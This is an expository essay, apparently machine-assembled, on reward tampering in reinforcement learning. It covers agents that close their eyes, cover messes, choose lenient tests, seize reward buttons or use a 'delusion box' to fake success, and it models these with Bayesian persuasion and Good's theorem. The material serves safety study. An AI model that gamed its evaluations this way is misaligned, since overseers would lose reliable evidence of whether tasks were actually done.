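# Agents rewarded for evidence of success, and why they may avoid or fake observations

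## Goals that an agent can see only through observations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. Over many trials, the agent learns to act in ways that bring in more reward. The people training it usually want some outcome in the world, such as a clean office or a program that works. But they have to compute the reward from evidence of that outcome, which may be a camera image, a test result or somebody's report. An agent that maximises this reward can raise it by bringing about the outcome, or sometimes by manipulating the evidence. Researchers have analysed the second possibility formally since at least 2011.

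Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give a standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of how machine-learning systems might cause accidents. They point out that most work on reinforcement learning assumes the agent experiences its reward directly, even when it sees only part of its environment. They imagine a robot that must keep an office clean but has only an imperfect view of part of it. The office displays no score, as a video game would, so the designers might base the reward on how many messes the robot sees, with full reward for seeing none. The robot could then earn full reward either by cleaning or by closing its eyes.

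### Event, observation and verdict

The event is the outcome in the world that the designers want, which here is a clean office. An observation is the information that a sensor, test or report gives about the world, such as an image with no messes in it. The evaluator is whatever turns observations into reward or approval. For the robot, it might be a short program that counts messes. In other cases, it is a person or a learned reward model, which is a program trained to predict human approval.

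When the robot turns off its camera, the office is still dirty, but the image is black and the program gives the robot the highest score. The program has counted correctly, since a black image contains no messes. The mistake is to infer from this that the office has no messes, which is reasonable only while the camera is on and pointing at the floor.

The state of the world is written $S$, the agent's action $A$, the observation $O$ and the reward $R$. *The Essence of Intelligence* (Poole and Mackworth, 2026) uses the same letters and adds $B$ for the agent's belief state, its internal summary of what its past actions and observations imply about the world. Credence, written $p$, is the probability that an agent or an evaluator gives to the event. The action changes the state, the state produces the observation, and the evaluator computes the reward from the observation, so $R$ depends on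 the event only through $O$. An observation that lowers $p$ is disconfirming. An observation is spoofable if the agent can make it look as if the event has happened when it has not.

### Two kinds of utility

An agent has an observation-based utility if its goal scores what it observes. It has a state-based utility if its goal scores the state of the world, as the agent's own model represents that state. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, set the two side by side for an agent that acts once. An agent that maximises observed reward values an action $a$ at

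$$V_{\text{obs}}(a)=\sum_{s,r}P(s\mid a)\,P(r\mid s)\,r,$$

while an agent with a state-based utility $u$ values it at

$$V_{\text{state}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,u(s).$$

Here $P(s\mid a)$ is the agent's probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $P(r\mid s)$ is its probability of observing reward $r$ in that state. The reward does not appear in the second formula.

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot's credence that the office is already clean is 0.2, that a round of cleaning would raise this to 0.95, and that with its eyes open it sees a mess whenever there is one. If its utility is based on observations, with a reward of 1 for seeing no mess and 0 otherwise, cleaning has a value of 0.95 and closing its eyes has a value of 1. If $u$ is instead 1 for a clean office and 0 for a dirty one, the value of an action is the probability that the office ends up clean. Cleaning still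 has a value of 0.95, but closing its eyes has a value of 0.2, because the robot would then see no mess whether or not the office was clean, so its credence would not change.

Hibbard (2012) proposed state-based utility functions in *Model-based Utility Functions*, in response to the delusion box, Ring and Orseau's model of any device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. He arrived at the idea partly by considering his own case. He wrote that his dogs were out of sight, and that he believed they were resting in the kitchen because he could not hear them. He cared about their happiness and judged them reasonably happy using his mental model, which he had built from earlier observations. An agent with a state-based utility function likewise still needs observations, but it uses them to infer the state of the world, and its utility depends on that state. Everitt and Hutter note that designers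 also have to write $u$ so that it works on the agent's internal representation of the world, which may be very hard if that representation is as opaque as a neural network's.

The related term "observation-utility maximizer" is easy to misread. Dewey (2011) introduced it in *Learning What to Value* as a contrast to the ordinary reward-maximising agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use a reward button to explain the contrast in *Embedded Agency*. If programmers press a button whenever the agent does something they like, a capable enough reward-maximising agent does best by taking control of the button. Moving the button into a box inside the agent does not help if the agent's goal is still high output from the box. Dewey's agent instead uses its current scoring rule to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans, and a plan to break into the box scores poorly under that rule.

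However, the rule still takes observations as its input. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains Dewey's term as optimising a reward function defined on the agent's history. By the definitions above, both agents therefore have observation-based utilities. Dewey's design removes the motive for seizing the button, but if the rule only counts visible messes, his agent has as much reason as any other to close its eyes.

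Scoring observations can work in principle. A history of actions and observations includes the robot's act of closing its eyes, so a rule that took the whole history into account could withhold the reward. Amodei and colleagues point out that some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to optimising the true objective, but that it often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use. The main obstacle is therefore the difficulty of writing such a rule, and designers tend to write one based on the latest image instead.

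### The apricot, and why the fault stays hidden

Closing one's eyes pays only where the evaluator treats the absence of bad news as success. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, works the other way round. The designers want the agent to put one apricot on a plate. A human observer watches the room and presses a button on seeing an apricot there, and the agent receives the button press as its reward. An agent that blinds this observer earns nothing. It has to produce a positive signal, and Yudkowsky lists four ways in which it could do so without an apricot:

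- it makes cheap fake apricots that fool the observer;
- it gains control of the physical button;
- it changes the relation between the button and what it receives as input;
- it gains control of the input channel that carries the reward.

Of the four cases, only the fake apricot deceives the observer, who sees what looks like an apricot on the plate and presses the button in good faith. In the other three, the observer may see that the plate is empty, but the agent bypasses the observer's judgment. Yudkowsky still treats all four as one problem, because in each, training has aimed the agent at a percept rather than the apricot itself.

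These problems may not show at first. A weak agent's only effective way to get the button pressed is to put an apricot on the plate, so learning to get the reward is the same as learning to deliver apricots. Yudkowsky turns this into a toy problem. In the first phase, the designers hold the agent's outputs within a narrow range. Some features of the environment, including the apricot, vary within that range, and the rest stay at zero. Under these conditions, the reward is 1 exactly when there is an apricot. Later the range widens and the other features begin to vary, and some of their settings yield reward with no apricot and less effort. No test of behaviour in the first phase could have distinguished an agent that pursues apricots from one that pursues reward, because both behave the same way in that phase.

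Yudkowsky predicts that the agent would move to the easier route once the range widened, but he says that nobody had tested the toy problem. His prediction also assumes that the reward keeps training the agent after the range widens. If training stopped first, we could not tell from the record which of the two goals the agent had learned. I think he still makes a strong case that good behaviour within a narrow range gives designers poor evidence about behaviour in a wide one.

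Everitt and Hutter make the same point with a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensors to report the maximum reward. Demski and Garrabrant place such cases close to what they call extremal Goodhart, a form of the rule that a measure stops being good when people optimise for it. They warn that the measure may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation. They also discuss systems that behave well in training while planning to take control later, but the agent in the toy problem needs no such plan. It behaves well because the other routes have not been open to it. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the agents of the day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. By this argument, that gives little reassurance about later agents.

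### Avoiding, choosing and faking

Amodei and colleagues suggest that the cleaning robot might disable its vision, hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new messes, or cover messes with something it cannot see through. The first two behaviours avoid observations that would reveal a mess. Covering a mess produces a false observation of success, because the robot's camera still works but the floor looks clean.

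An agent can also choose a lenient test, which falls between avoiding observations and faking them. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designers of an office-cleaning robot would like to know how happy the user would be after looking at the result in detail for a few hours, but can practically check only whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. If the robot can influence which check is used, it can favour one that a dirty office often passes. A programming agent does the same when it runs only the easy tests on its own code.

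Two probabilities describe any such check: the chance of a good result if the event has happened, and the chance if it has not. The figures below are again invented and start from a credence of 0.5 that the office is clean.

| What the robot does | Chance of "no mess found" if clean | Chance of "no mess found" if dirty | Credence after "no mess found", for someone who knows what the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
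| Undergoes a careful inspection | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Arranges a glance from the doorway | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Closes its eyes | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Covers any messes, then undergoes the careful inspection | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

An evaluator that considers only whether a mess was found, and rewards "no mess found", will reward a dirty office 5 per cent of the time in the first row and at least 60 per cent of the time in all the others. An evaluator that also tracks how the result was obtained can do better against the glance and the closed eyes, because a glance is weak evidence and a black image does not look like a clean floor. But a covered mess does look like a clean floor, so an evaluator that has no information about the cover will use the first row and arrive at 0.95.

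Avoidance thus leaves the evaluator with too little information, while faking leaves it with wrong information. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with a fridge. Deciding to look in the fridge should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk there should. People would delude themselves if they opened the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes. A rule requiring them to look would stop them from refusing to open the fridge, but not from using the picture.

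Amodei and colleagues consider capping the reward, which can block strategies with a small chance of an enormous payoff. A cap does not stop the robot from closing its eyes, because doing so earns only the reward it would have received for a clean office.

### Tampering with an observation, or exploiting a bad reward

Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the input to a reward function as changing the relation between the environment and that input "beyond its intended range of variation". Observation tampering has the same sense here. A robot that turns its head changes how its camera image relates to the office around it, but this isn't tampering because the change is within the intended range. Their examples of tampering include a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving.

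The important relation is between the observation and the features of the world that the task is about. Everitt and colleagues explain why with the example of a picture placed in front of a camera. The designers were relying on the camera's image to vary with the dirt on the floor. With the picture in place, it no longer does, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

Under this definition, whether an agent tampers is a separate question from whether it avoids or fakes observations. A robot that faces the wall for a minute avoids an observation without tampering, if its designers meant it to be free to move its head, but a robot that disables its camera avoids observations by tampering. The boundary between these cases depends on what the designers intended, which they may never have decided.

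Other failures involve no false or missing observation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. In one version, the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 2 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the proxy, the reward that the robot actually gets, is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two. The robot cleans the attic. It has deceived nobody, and every sensor has correctly reported which room is clean, but the proxy ranks the outcomes in the wrong order. For this household, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms whose true order it reverses.

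Amodei and colleagues describe a similar case in which the designers reward the robot for the amount of bleach it uses, because bleach use and cleanliness usually go together. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. Everitt and colleagues treat observation tampering as one way of gaming a reward and cases like the bleach example as another, in which the agent leaves its observations alone and reaches states that the reward function overvalues. Better sensors would help with the hidden messes but not with the bleach, because even a perfectly accurate bleach meter would still reward the robot for pouring bleach down the drain.

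## When an agent gains by avoiding or choosing its observations

The cleaning robot gained by closing its eyes because its evaluator treated a black image as proof of a clean floor. Suppose the designers correct that mistake by basing the reward on the credence, given the evidence, that the floor is clean. A black image then gets the robot only the reward for the prior credence. The robot may still gain by refusing an inspection or arranging one inspection instead of another, depending on how the reward varies with credence.

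Suppose a test returns "yes" with probability 0.9 if an event has happened, and "no" with probability 0.9 if it has not. The agent and the evaluator both know this, and they start with the same credence in the event.

### Why a test cannot raise credence on average

Write $E$ for the event and $p$ for the credence in it before the test, called the prior. An agent that updates correctly will move from $p$ to either $P(E\mid\text{yes})$ or $P(E\mid\text{no})$. Weighting each posterior by the probability of the result that leads to it gives

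$$P(\text{yes})\,P(E\mid\text{yes})+P(\text{no})\,P(E\mid\text{no})=P(E,\text{yes})+P(E,\text{no})=P(E).$$

Each product on the left is the probability that the event has happened and the test returns a particular result. The test must return one result or the other, so the two products add up to the probability of the event. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior for any test. From a prior of 0.5, the 90 per cent test moves credence to 0.9 half the time and to 0.1 the other half, which averages to 0.5.

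Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Probability theorists know it as the law of iterated expectations. Yudkowsky's example of a violation comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described the reasoning used in witch trials. Courts treated a bad life as a sign of guilt, but they treated a good life as one too, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. Both can't be evidence of guilt, because if a good life raises the probability of guilt, a bad life has to lower it.

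The rule fixes the average change in credence, but individual changes can differ greatly in size. From a prior of 0.85, the 90 per cent test returns "yes" with probability 0.78 and raises credence by 0.13, to 0.98. It returns "no" with probability 0.22 and lowers credence by 0.46, to 0.39. A confident agent can therefore expect a small rise in credence most of the time and a large fall occasionally.

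In value learning, an agent is uncertain what it should want and learns it from evidence. Researchers in this field have proposed a counterpart for goals, called conservation of expected ethics.

### How satisfaction depends on credence

Let $f(p)$ be the agent's satisfaction at credence $p$, which here means only the number whose expected value the agent maximises. It might be a reward from an evaluator or a term in the agent's own utility function. Such a goal is observation-based, since credence depends on what the agent has observed. Suppose also that the test is free and that nothing the agent does afterwards can change the event. The agent then compares $f(p)$ with

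$$P(\text{yes})\,f\big(P(E\mid\text{yes})\big)+P(\text{no})\,f\big(P(E\mid\text{no})\big).$$

If an agent's satisfaction equals its credence that it has succeeded, then by conservation of expected evidence, its expected satisfaction is the same whether or not it takes a test. With a prior of 0.5, it expects 0.5 either way, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the test.

If satisfaction is the square root of credence, the agent gets $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$ without the test. With the test, it gets $\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.95$ or $\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$ with equal probability, which averages 0.63. The test raises or lowers credence by 0.4, but the rise adds only 0.24 to satisfaction while the fall removes 0.39. The agent therefore avoids the test, even though it is free and the agent has no false beliefs about it.

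If satisfaction is the square of credence, the preference reverses. The agent gets 0.25 without the test and an average of 0.41 with it, because near-certainty of success is worth much more to it than a moderate credence. By Jensen's inequality, a test never raises the agent's expected satisfaction if $f$ is concave, meaning that each increase in credence adds less than the one before, and never lowers it if $f$ is convex, meaning that each increase adds more.

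Many evaluators, however, use a pass mark. A reviewer approves a program once she is confident enough that it works, and any further confidence does not benefit the programmer. Suppose satisfaction is 1 if credence is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. At a prior of 0.85, the agent already has 1. If it takes the 90 per cent test, it keeps that 1 only if the result is "yes", which has probability 0.78, so it refuses the test. By refusing, it also gives up a 22 per cent chance of learning that the event probably did not happen.

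At a prior of 0.5, the same agent chooses to take the test, because its satisfaction is already 0 and the test has an even chance of raising it to 1. A pass mark can therefore produce an agent that keeps testing its work until it passes and then stops. If the agent can repeat the 90 per cent test without limit, with independent errors, and stop as soon as credence reaches 0.8, its chance of ever reaching that mark is about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for a single test. The chance is higher even though no result is faked and the evaluator sees them all.

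### Choosing a lenient test

The agent can do better still if it can choose the design of the test. At a prior of 0.5, a perfect test satisfies it half the time, whenever the event has happened. A lenient test might return "yes" every time the event has happened and a quarter of the time when it has not. The probability of "yes" is then $0.5+0.5\times 0.25=0.625$, and credence after "yes" is $0.5/0.625=0.8$, which is exactly enough to satisfy the agent. The agent therefore prefers the lenient test, with an expected satisfaction of 0.625, to the perfect one, with 0.5, and it doesn't need to deceive anybody about how lenient the test is.

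Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, analysed this problem for a sender who chooses what information to produce and a receiver who acts on it. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a credence of 0.3 in guilt and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor must by law report whatever he finds, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. A fully informative investigation would lead to the conviction of 30 per cent of defendants. The investigation that gets him the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of the time, even though she knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

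The same two features explain his choice and the agent's choice of test. First, a "yes" leaves credence exactly at the threshold, because any higher confidence would be wasted. If a "yes" left credence at 0.9, the test could return "yes" for some more failures and still satisfy the agent. Second, a "no" makes it certain that the event has not happened. The lenient test never returns "no" for a success, since that would give up a "yes" that the agent could have had. The agent loses nothing when a "no" lowers its credence from 0.5 to 0, because its satisfaction is 0 at every credence below 0.8.

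Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a general method for finding the best test, which uses the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph of $f$. The height of this curve at the prior is the most the agent can expect from any test. The square-root graph is already concave, so no test improves on having none. For the square, the curve is the straight line from 0 at credence 0 to 1 at credence 1, which a perfect test attains. For the pass mark of 0.8, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at credence 0 to 1 at credence 0.8, and is flat after that. At a prior of 0.5 its height is $0.5/0.8=0.625$, so no test can beat the lenient one.

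The sender and the receiver can also be the same agent. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their model is closely related to earlier work on people who have preferences about their own beliefs and choose what information to obtain. An agent that is satisfied by its own credence is both the prosecutor and the judge. It picks the test, knows exactly how lenient the test is, and updates correctly on the result, yet it still gains from choosing the test.

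The model assumes that the sender cannot distort or conceal the result once it is in. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in several settings, such as medical research, where the major journals consider only trials whose designs the researchers registered before enrolling anyone. Registration prevents researchers from hiding a bad result, but they still choose the design. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a pharmaceutical company that decides which animal tests to run first. Likewise, an agent required to report every test it runs could still choose the lenient test. Its designers would also have to choose the test themselves, or at least limit how often it may pass a failure.

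### Why an agent that values the event accepts free tests

An agent with a state-based utility behaves differently. Suppose the event is worth 1 to it, and it can make a repair that guarantees the event but lowers its utility by 0.2. It gets 0.8 if it repairs, and expects $p$, its probability for the event, if it leaves things alone. At a prior of 0.5 without a test, it does best to repair. If it first runs the 90 per cent test, it can leave things alone after "yes", which is worth 0.9, and repair after "no", which is worth 0.8. The two results are equally likely, so testing first yields 0.85 on average, compared with 0.8 without the test.

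The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates correctly never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Torsell finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also proved that an agent can expect to gain from free information, in a note published posthumously as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

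The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets the proof out by comparing two formulas. Let $K_i$ be the possible states, $A_j$ the available acts, $e_k$ the possible results of the experiment and $U$ the agent's utility. The value of deciding now is on the left, and the value of deciding after the result is on the right:

$$\max_j\sum_k\sum_i P(K_i)P(e_k\mid K_i)\,U(A_j,K_i)\;\le\;\sum_k\max_j\sum_i P(K_i)P(e_k\mid K_i)\,U(A_j,K_i).$$

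On the left, the agent has to choose one act for all the results, while on the right it can choose a different act for each. Since it could still choose the same act every time, it cannot do worse. It does strictly better if some result that might occur would change its decision.

In the repair example, the best the agent can get at credence $p$ is the larger of $p$ and 0.8. This function is convex, so the theorem is consistent with the earlier result about the shape of $f$. The next table compares the goals at a prior of 0.5. Only the last row includes the option of repair. In the other rows, the agent can do nothing after the test.

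| What the agent maximises | No test | 90 per cent test | Perfect test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root of credence | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Square of credence | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 if credence is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Value of the event, less any repair | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

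The agent with the pass mark does best with the lenient test, which is worth nothing to the agent that values the event. After "yes", credence is 0.8 and leaving things alone is no better than repairing, so neither result gives the agent that values the event a reason to change its plan. At a prior of 0.85, the two agents also disagree about the 90 per cent test. The agent with the pass mark refuses it, but taking it would raise the other agent's expected utility from 0.85 to 0.94, because after a "no" that agent would make a repair it would otherwise have skipped.

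Good's theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing it values, including time, to get the information. Looking must not change the states that determine whether the agent's acts succeed, or how much it values the outcomes. The same acts must remain available afterwards, and the agent must expect to update correctly and choose by the same utilities. *Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to observations that shift the agent's probabilities without making it certain of anything, such as a glimpse in poor light.

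Without these conditions, the theorem fails. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, a review of research in economics and psychology, describe several cases:

- A union leader avoids polling the workers about management's first offer, so that management cannot be sure how little they would accept.
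- Somebody who wants a piece of cake avoids learning how unhealthy it is, because the knowledge would affect what she does next.
- A gambler wants a bet that pays only if his team wins both of two games. He expects to lose his nerve if he sees the team win the first, so he doesn't watch it until it is too late to change the bet.

Wheeler describes a standard reply to supposed exceptions, which is that learning has a hidden drawback in those cases. This works well for the union leader, who would get a worse agreement because of the poll. It works less well for the gambler. The decision theorist Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that such preferences violate expected utility theory, so the theorem never applied to him. The reply could also cover the agent with the square-root satisfaction, by counting its loss from bad news as a drawback. But then the principle would be true of almost any agent,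 and we could no longer use it to predict that the agent will look.

An agent can also ignore evidence without wanting to avoid it. Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) gives the example of an agent that maximises love and cannot give any utility to a universe where love isn't real. The agent may seem to disregard evidence that love isn't real. Demski notes that we can interpret this as a very low prior for such universes or as not caring what happens in them, and the agent's choices fit both equally well. By Good's theorem, evidence has no value to an agent if no result would change what it does. To show that an agent is avoiding bad news, one would need to see it give something up to escape a test, or turn down a free test that could have improved its decision.

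### Agents that know more than the evaluator, and agents that force a "yes"

So far the agent and the evaluator have shared a prior. In practice, an agent that has just done a task may know more than the evaluator about how it went. Conservation of expected evidence limits only what each party can expect about its own credence, so an agent can expect a test to move somebody else's credence in a particular direction. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, proves a general version of this result for two people, Anne and Bob, with different priors. Under certain ordering conditions, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's average estimate closer to her own prior estimate.

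Suppose the evaluator's credence is 0.5, the test is right 90 per cent of the time, and the agent's reward equals the evaluator's final credence. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of its success gives "yes" a probability of 0.82 and expects her final credence to average 0.76. An agent that is only 10 per cent sure expects it to average 0.24. So the confident agent wants the test and the doubtful one wants to avoid it, even though the reward is linear in the evaluator's credence and an agent that shared her initial credence would be indifferent. An evaluator who understands this should lower her credence when an agent turns down a free test, so refusing is no longer a safe way to keep the prior credence.

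So far the tests have been real, but an agent can also force a "yes", as the robot does when it covers a mess before an inspection. From a shared prior of 0.5, an evaluator who still trusts the 90 per cent test moves to 0.9 every time, so her average posterior is also 0.9. With an honest test, the average would stay at 0.5. Conservation of expected evidence still holds under the evaluator's own beliefs, because she expected a "no" half the time, but the agent has made a "no" impossible.

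If the evaluator knows that the agent always forces a "yes", her credence stays at 0.5 and the agent gains nothing. An agent that is satisfied by its own credence also gains nothing by forcing a result if it remembers doing so, though it can still avoid a test or choose a lenient one. By contrast, the fixed program that counts messes makes no adjustment for forcing.

Between these extremes, the agent's gain depends on how much the evaluator underestimates how often it forces the result. Suppose she believes that the agent forces a "yes" half the time and otherwise leaves the test alone. Her credence after a "yes" is then 0.63. If the agent actually forces a "yes" every time, her credence is always 0.63, which is still above 0.5. If she estimates the rate correctly, her expected credence is 0.5, so an agent whose reward is proportional to her credence gains nothing.

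A pass mark complicates this slightly. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent could force the result in exactly one case in seven, and even an evaluator who knew the rate would have a credence of 0.8 after a "yes". The agent would then pass 57 per cent of the time instead of 50. In effect, the forcing makes the test more lenient. But this works only if something holds the agent to that rate. As long as the evaluator accepts every "yes", the agent would do better to force more of them, and an evaluator who anticipated this would stop accepting them.

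Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other communication game lets a sender gain more than their model does, where the sender commits to a test and reports its result honestly. Their receiver understands how the sender produces the information, an assumption that Kamenica (2019) repeats in a later review of the field. If such an evaluator has a prior of 0.5 and a pass mark of 0.8, an agent can therefore pass at most 62.5 per cent of the time, however it combines choosing, concealing and reporting. An agent that forces a "yes" passes every time against an evaluator who takes every "yes" at face value, but it exceeds the limit only because that evaluator doesn't allow for spoofing.

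### What economists add about people who prefer not to know

Economists developed models of satisfaction from beliefs to explain human behaviour. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to people who have feelings about an outcome before they know what it is. Somebody waiting for a medical result, for example, may be anxious whatever the result turns out to be. In their theory, utility depends on both future outcomes and beliefs about them, so it includes the function $f$ as well as the value of the event. They also show that these feelings can make preferences inconsistent over time, which violates one of the conditions of Good's theorem.

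Golman and colleagues count a person as actively avoiding information only if she knows it is available and would avoid it even if it were free. In one experiment they describe, Ganguly and Tasoff offered people test results for two incurable herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus, and 16 per cent did so for the second, which most of them considered more serious. Since these people paid not to know, the cost of the test cannot explain their choice.

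Concave satisfaction would explain why people avoid information, but Golman and colleagues object that it predicts far more avoidance than people show. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, participants paid to learn which state of the world they were in, even though the same decision was best in every state. A pass mark predicts avoidance in fewer cases. Golman and colleagues discuss a model by Kőszegi in which people make coarse judgments about themselves, and those whose evidence is just above the threshold for a favourable judgment avoid any more of it, as the agent at 0.85 does.

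The pass mark also implies that someone with little hope has nothing to lose by looking, but people in that position often avoid looking. Women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or disappearing. Golman and colleagues suggest that news attracts attention, so confirming a suspicion can be more painful than having it. Neither the square root nor the pass mark includes this effect, because both make satisfaction depend only on the agent's credence, not on how the agent arrived at it.

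People are much more willing to take a test when they can act on the result. In a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi, 33 to 47 per cent of people were willing to take a genetic test if there was no treatment for the condition, and 80 to 93 per cent if there was one. The model gives a similar result when the agent with the square-root satisfaction can make the sure repair, which subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. At a prior of 0.5, it gets 0.8 by repairing without a test and 0.87 by testing first, so it no longer avoids the test. The agent with the pass mark at 0.85 still does. It already gets 1 without testing, and testing would give it 0.96, because it would sometimes have to make the repair and lose 0.2. Making failures easy to fix would therefore stop the first agent from avoiding the test, but not the second.

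People also avoid information in ways that damage the outcome. Berglas and Jones gave some participants a test with insoluble questions, then told them they had done well, whatever their answers. Before a second test that they expected to be similar, participants could choose between a drug supposed to improve their performance and one supposed to impair it. Those who had faced the insoluble questions chose the impairing drug significantly more often. They could then learn little about their ability from a poor result. In the models above, avoiding a test does not affect the event, but an agent satisfied by a belief about its own competence could have a reason to make the event less likely.

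In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) model agents who hold whatever beliefs maximise their average happiness over time. Optimism makes an agent happier while it waits, but it also leads to worse decisions. A small bias typically brings a first-order gain in happiness from anticipation and only a second-order loss in outcomes, because a slight departure from the best decision does very little harm. The agents cannot believe in something impossible, such as winning a lottery without a ticket.

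In the repair example, an agent can be very optimistic without doing worse. Suppose the true probability of the event is 0.5 and the agent's prior is higher. With the 90 per cent test, the agent still leaves things alone after "yes" and repairs after "no", so the bias does no harm until the prior passes about 0.97. Beyond that point, even a "no" leaves its credence above 0.8, so it never repairs, and the true expected value of its policy falls from 0.85 to 0.5.

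An agent of this kind cannot tell from its own reasoning that it is biased. Brunnermeier and Parker require its beliefs to satisfy the law of iterated expectations, so its expected posterior equals its prior by its own probabilities. The record of many tests would reveal the bias. If the agent's prior is 0.7 and the true probability is 0.5, it expects its credence to average 0.7 after the 90 per cent test, but the actual average will be 0.58.

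## Agents that can replace their own inputs

Unlike an agent whose utility depends on its credence that it has succeeded, an agent whose utility depends directly on its observations can gain from a result it remembers forcing. If it can write its own observations, it can write the ones that score best, and knowing that it wrote them doesn't lower the score.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what four agents would do in this position. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent. At each step $t$, the world sends out an observation $o^e_t$, and the box passes on

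$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. The rest of the action goes out to the world as usual. At first $d_t$ leaves every observation unchanged. The cleaning robot could replace it with a program that outputs a picture of a clean floor whatever the camera picks up.

### Four agents with a delusion box

All four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be its environment, gives shorter programs more prior weight, and discards the ones that conflict with what it observes. No real computer could run it, but it shows what an agent would do if it learned and planned perfectly. The four agents value a history $h$ of actions and observations at

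$$V(h)=w(h)\,u(h)+\max_a\sum_o\rho(o\mid ha)\,V(hao).$$

Here $u$ is the utility of the history, $w$ is the weight the agent gives to that moment, and $\rho$ is the probability the agent assigns to the next observation $o$ after it takes action $a$. The agents differ only in $u$ and $w$.

| Agent | Utility | Which steps count | Keeps using the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | A fixed number of future steps, equally | Yes |
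| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, but each step counts half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | A fixed number of future steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior weight of all the programs that still fit the history | One step, a fixed distance ahead | No |

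Let $P$ be the reward-seeking agent's probability that it has a delusion box, and $r$ the average reward it would get without using one. If it programs the box to output a reward of 1, it expects at least $P$ per step, since at worst it gets nothing when there is no box. If it does not try, it expects at most $Pr+(1-P)$, because it gets $r$ when there is a box and cannot get more than 1 when there isn't. Trying is therefore better once

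$$P>Pr+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For an agent that averages 0.6 without the box, the threshold is 0.71. The agent may well start using the box at a lower $P$, because both sides of the comparison make the assumptions least favorable to using it. Suppose instead that the agent expects 0.6 from honest work whether or not there is a box, and 0.5 from trying to use a box that does not exist. Trying is then worth $P+0.5(1-P)$, which exceeds 0.6 when $P$ is above 0.2.

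The goal-seeking agent has a goal such as seeing a clean floor, and its utility depends only on its observations, however it produced them. The value of success halves with every step, so success after $n$ steps is worth $2^{-n}$. Suppose the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal has 3 steps, while the real route has 8. Using the box is worth at least $P/8$ and the real route is worth $1/256$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds $1/32$. In general, the threshold is $2^{f-r}$, where $f$ is the length of the faked string and $r$ is the length of the real route.

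That low threshold depends heavily on the agent's impatience. If each step reduced the value of success by a tenth instead of a half, the threshold in the same example would be $0.9^5$, or 0.59. If faking success took as long as achieving it, the threshold would be 1, so the agent would have no reason from this comparison to prefer the box.

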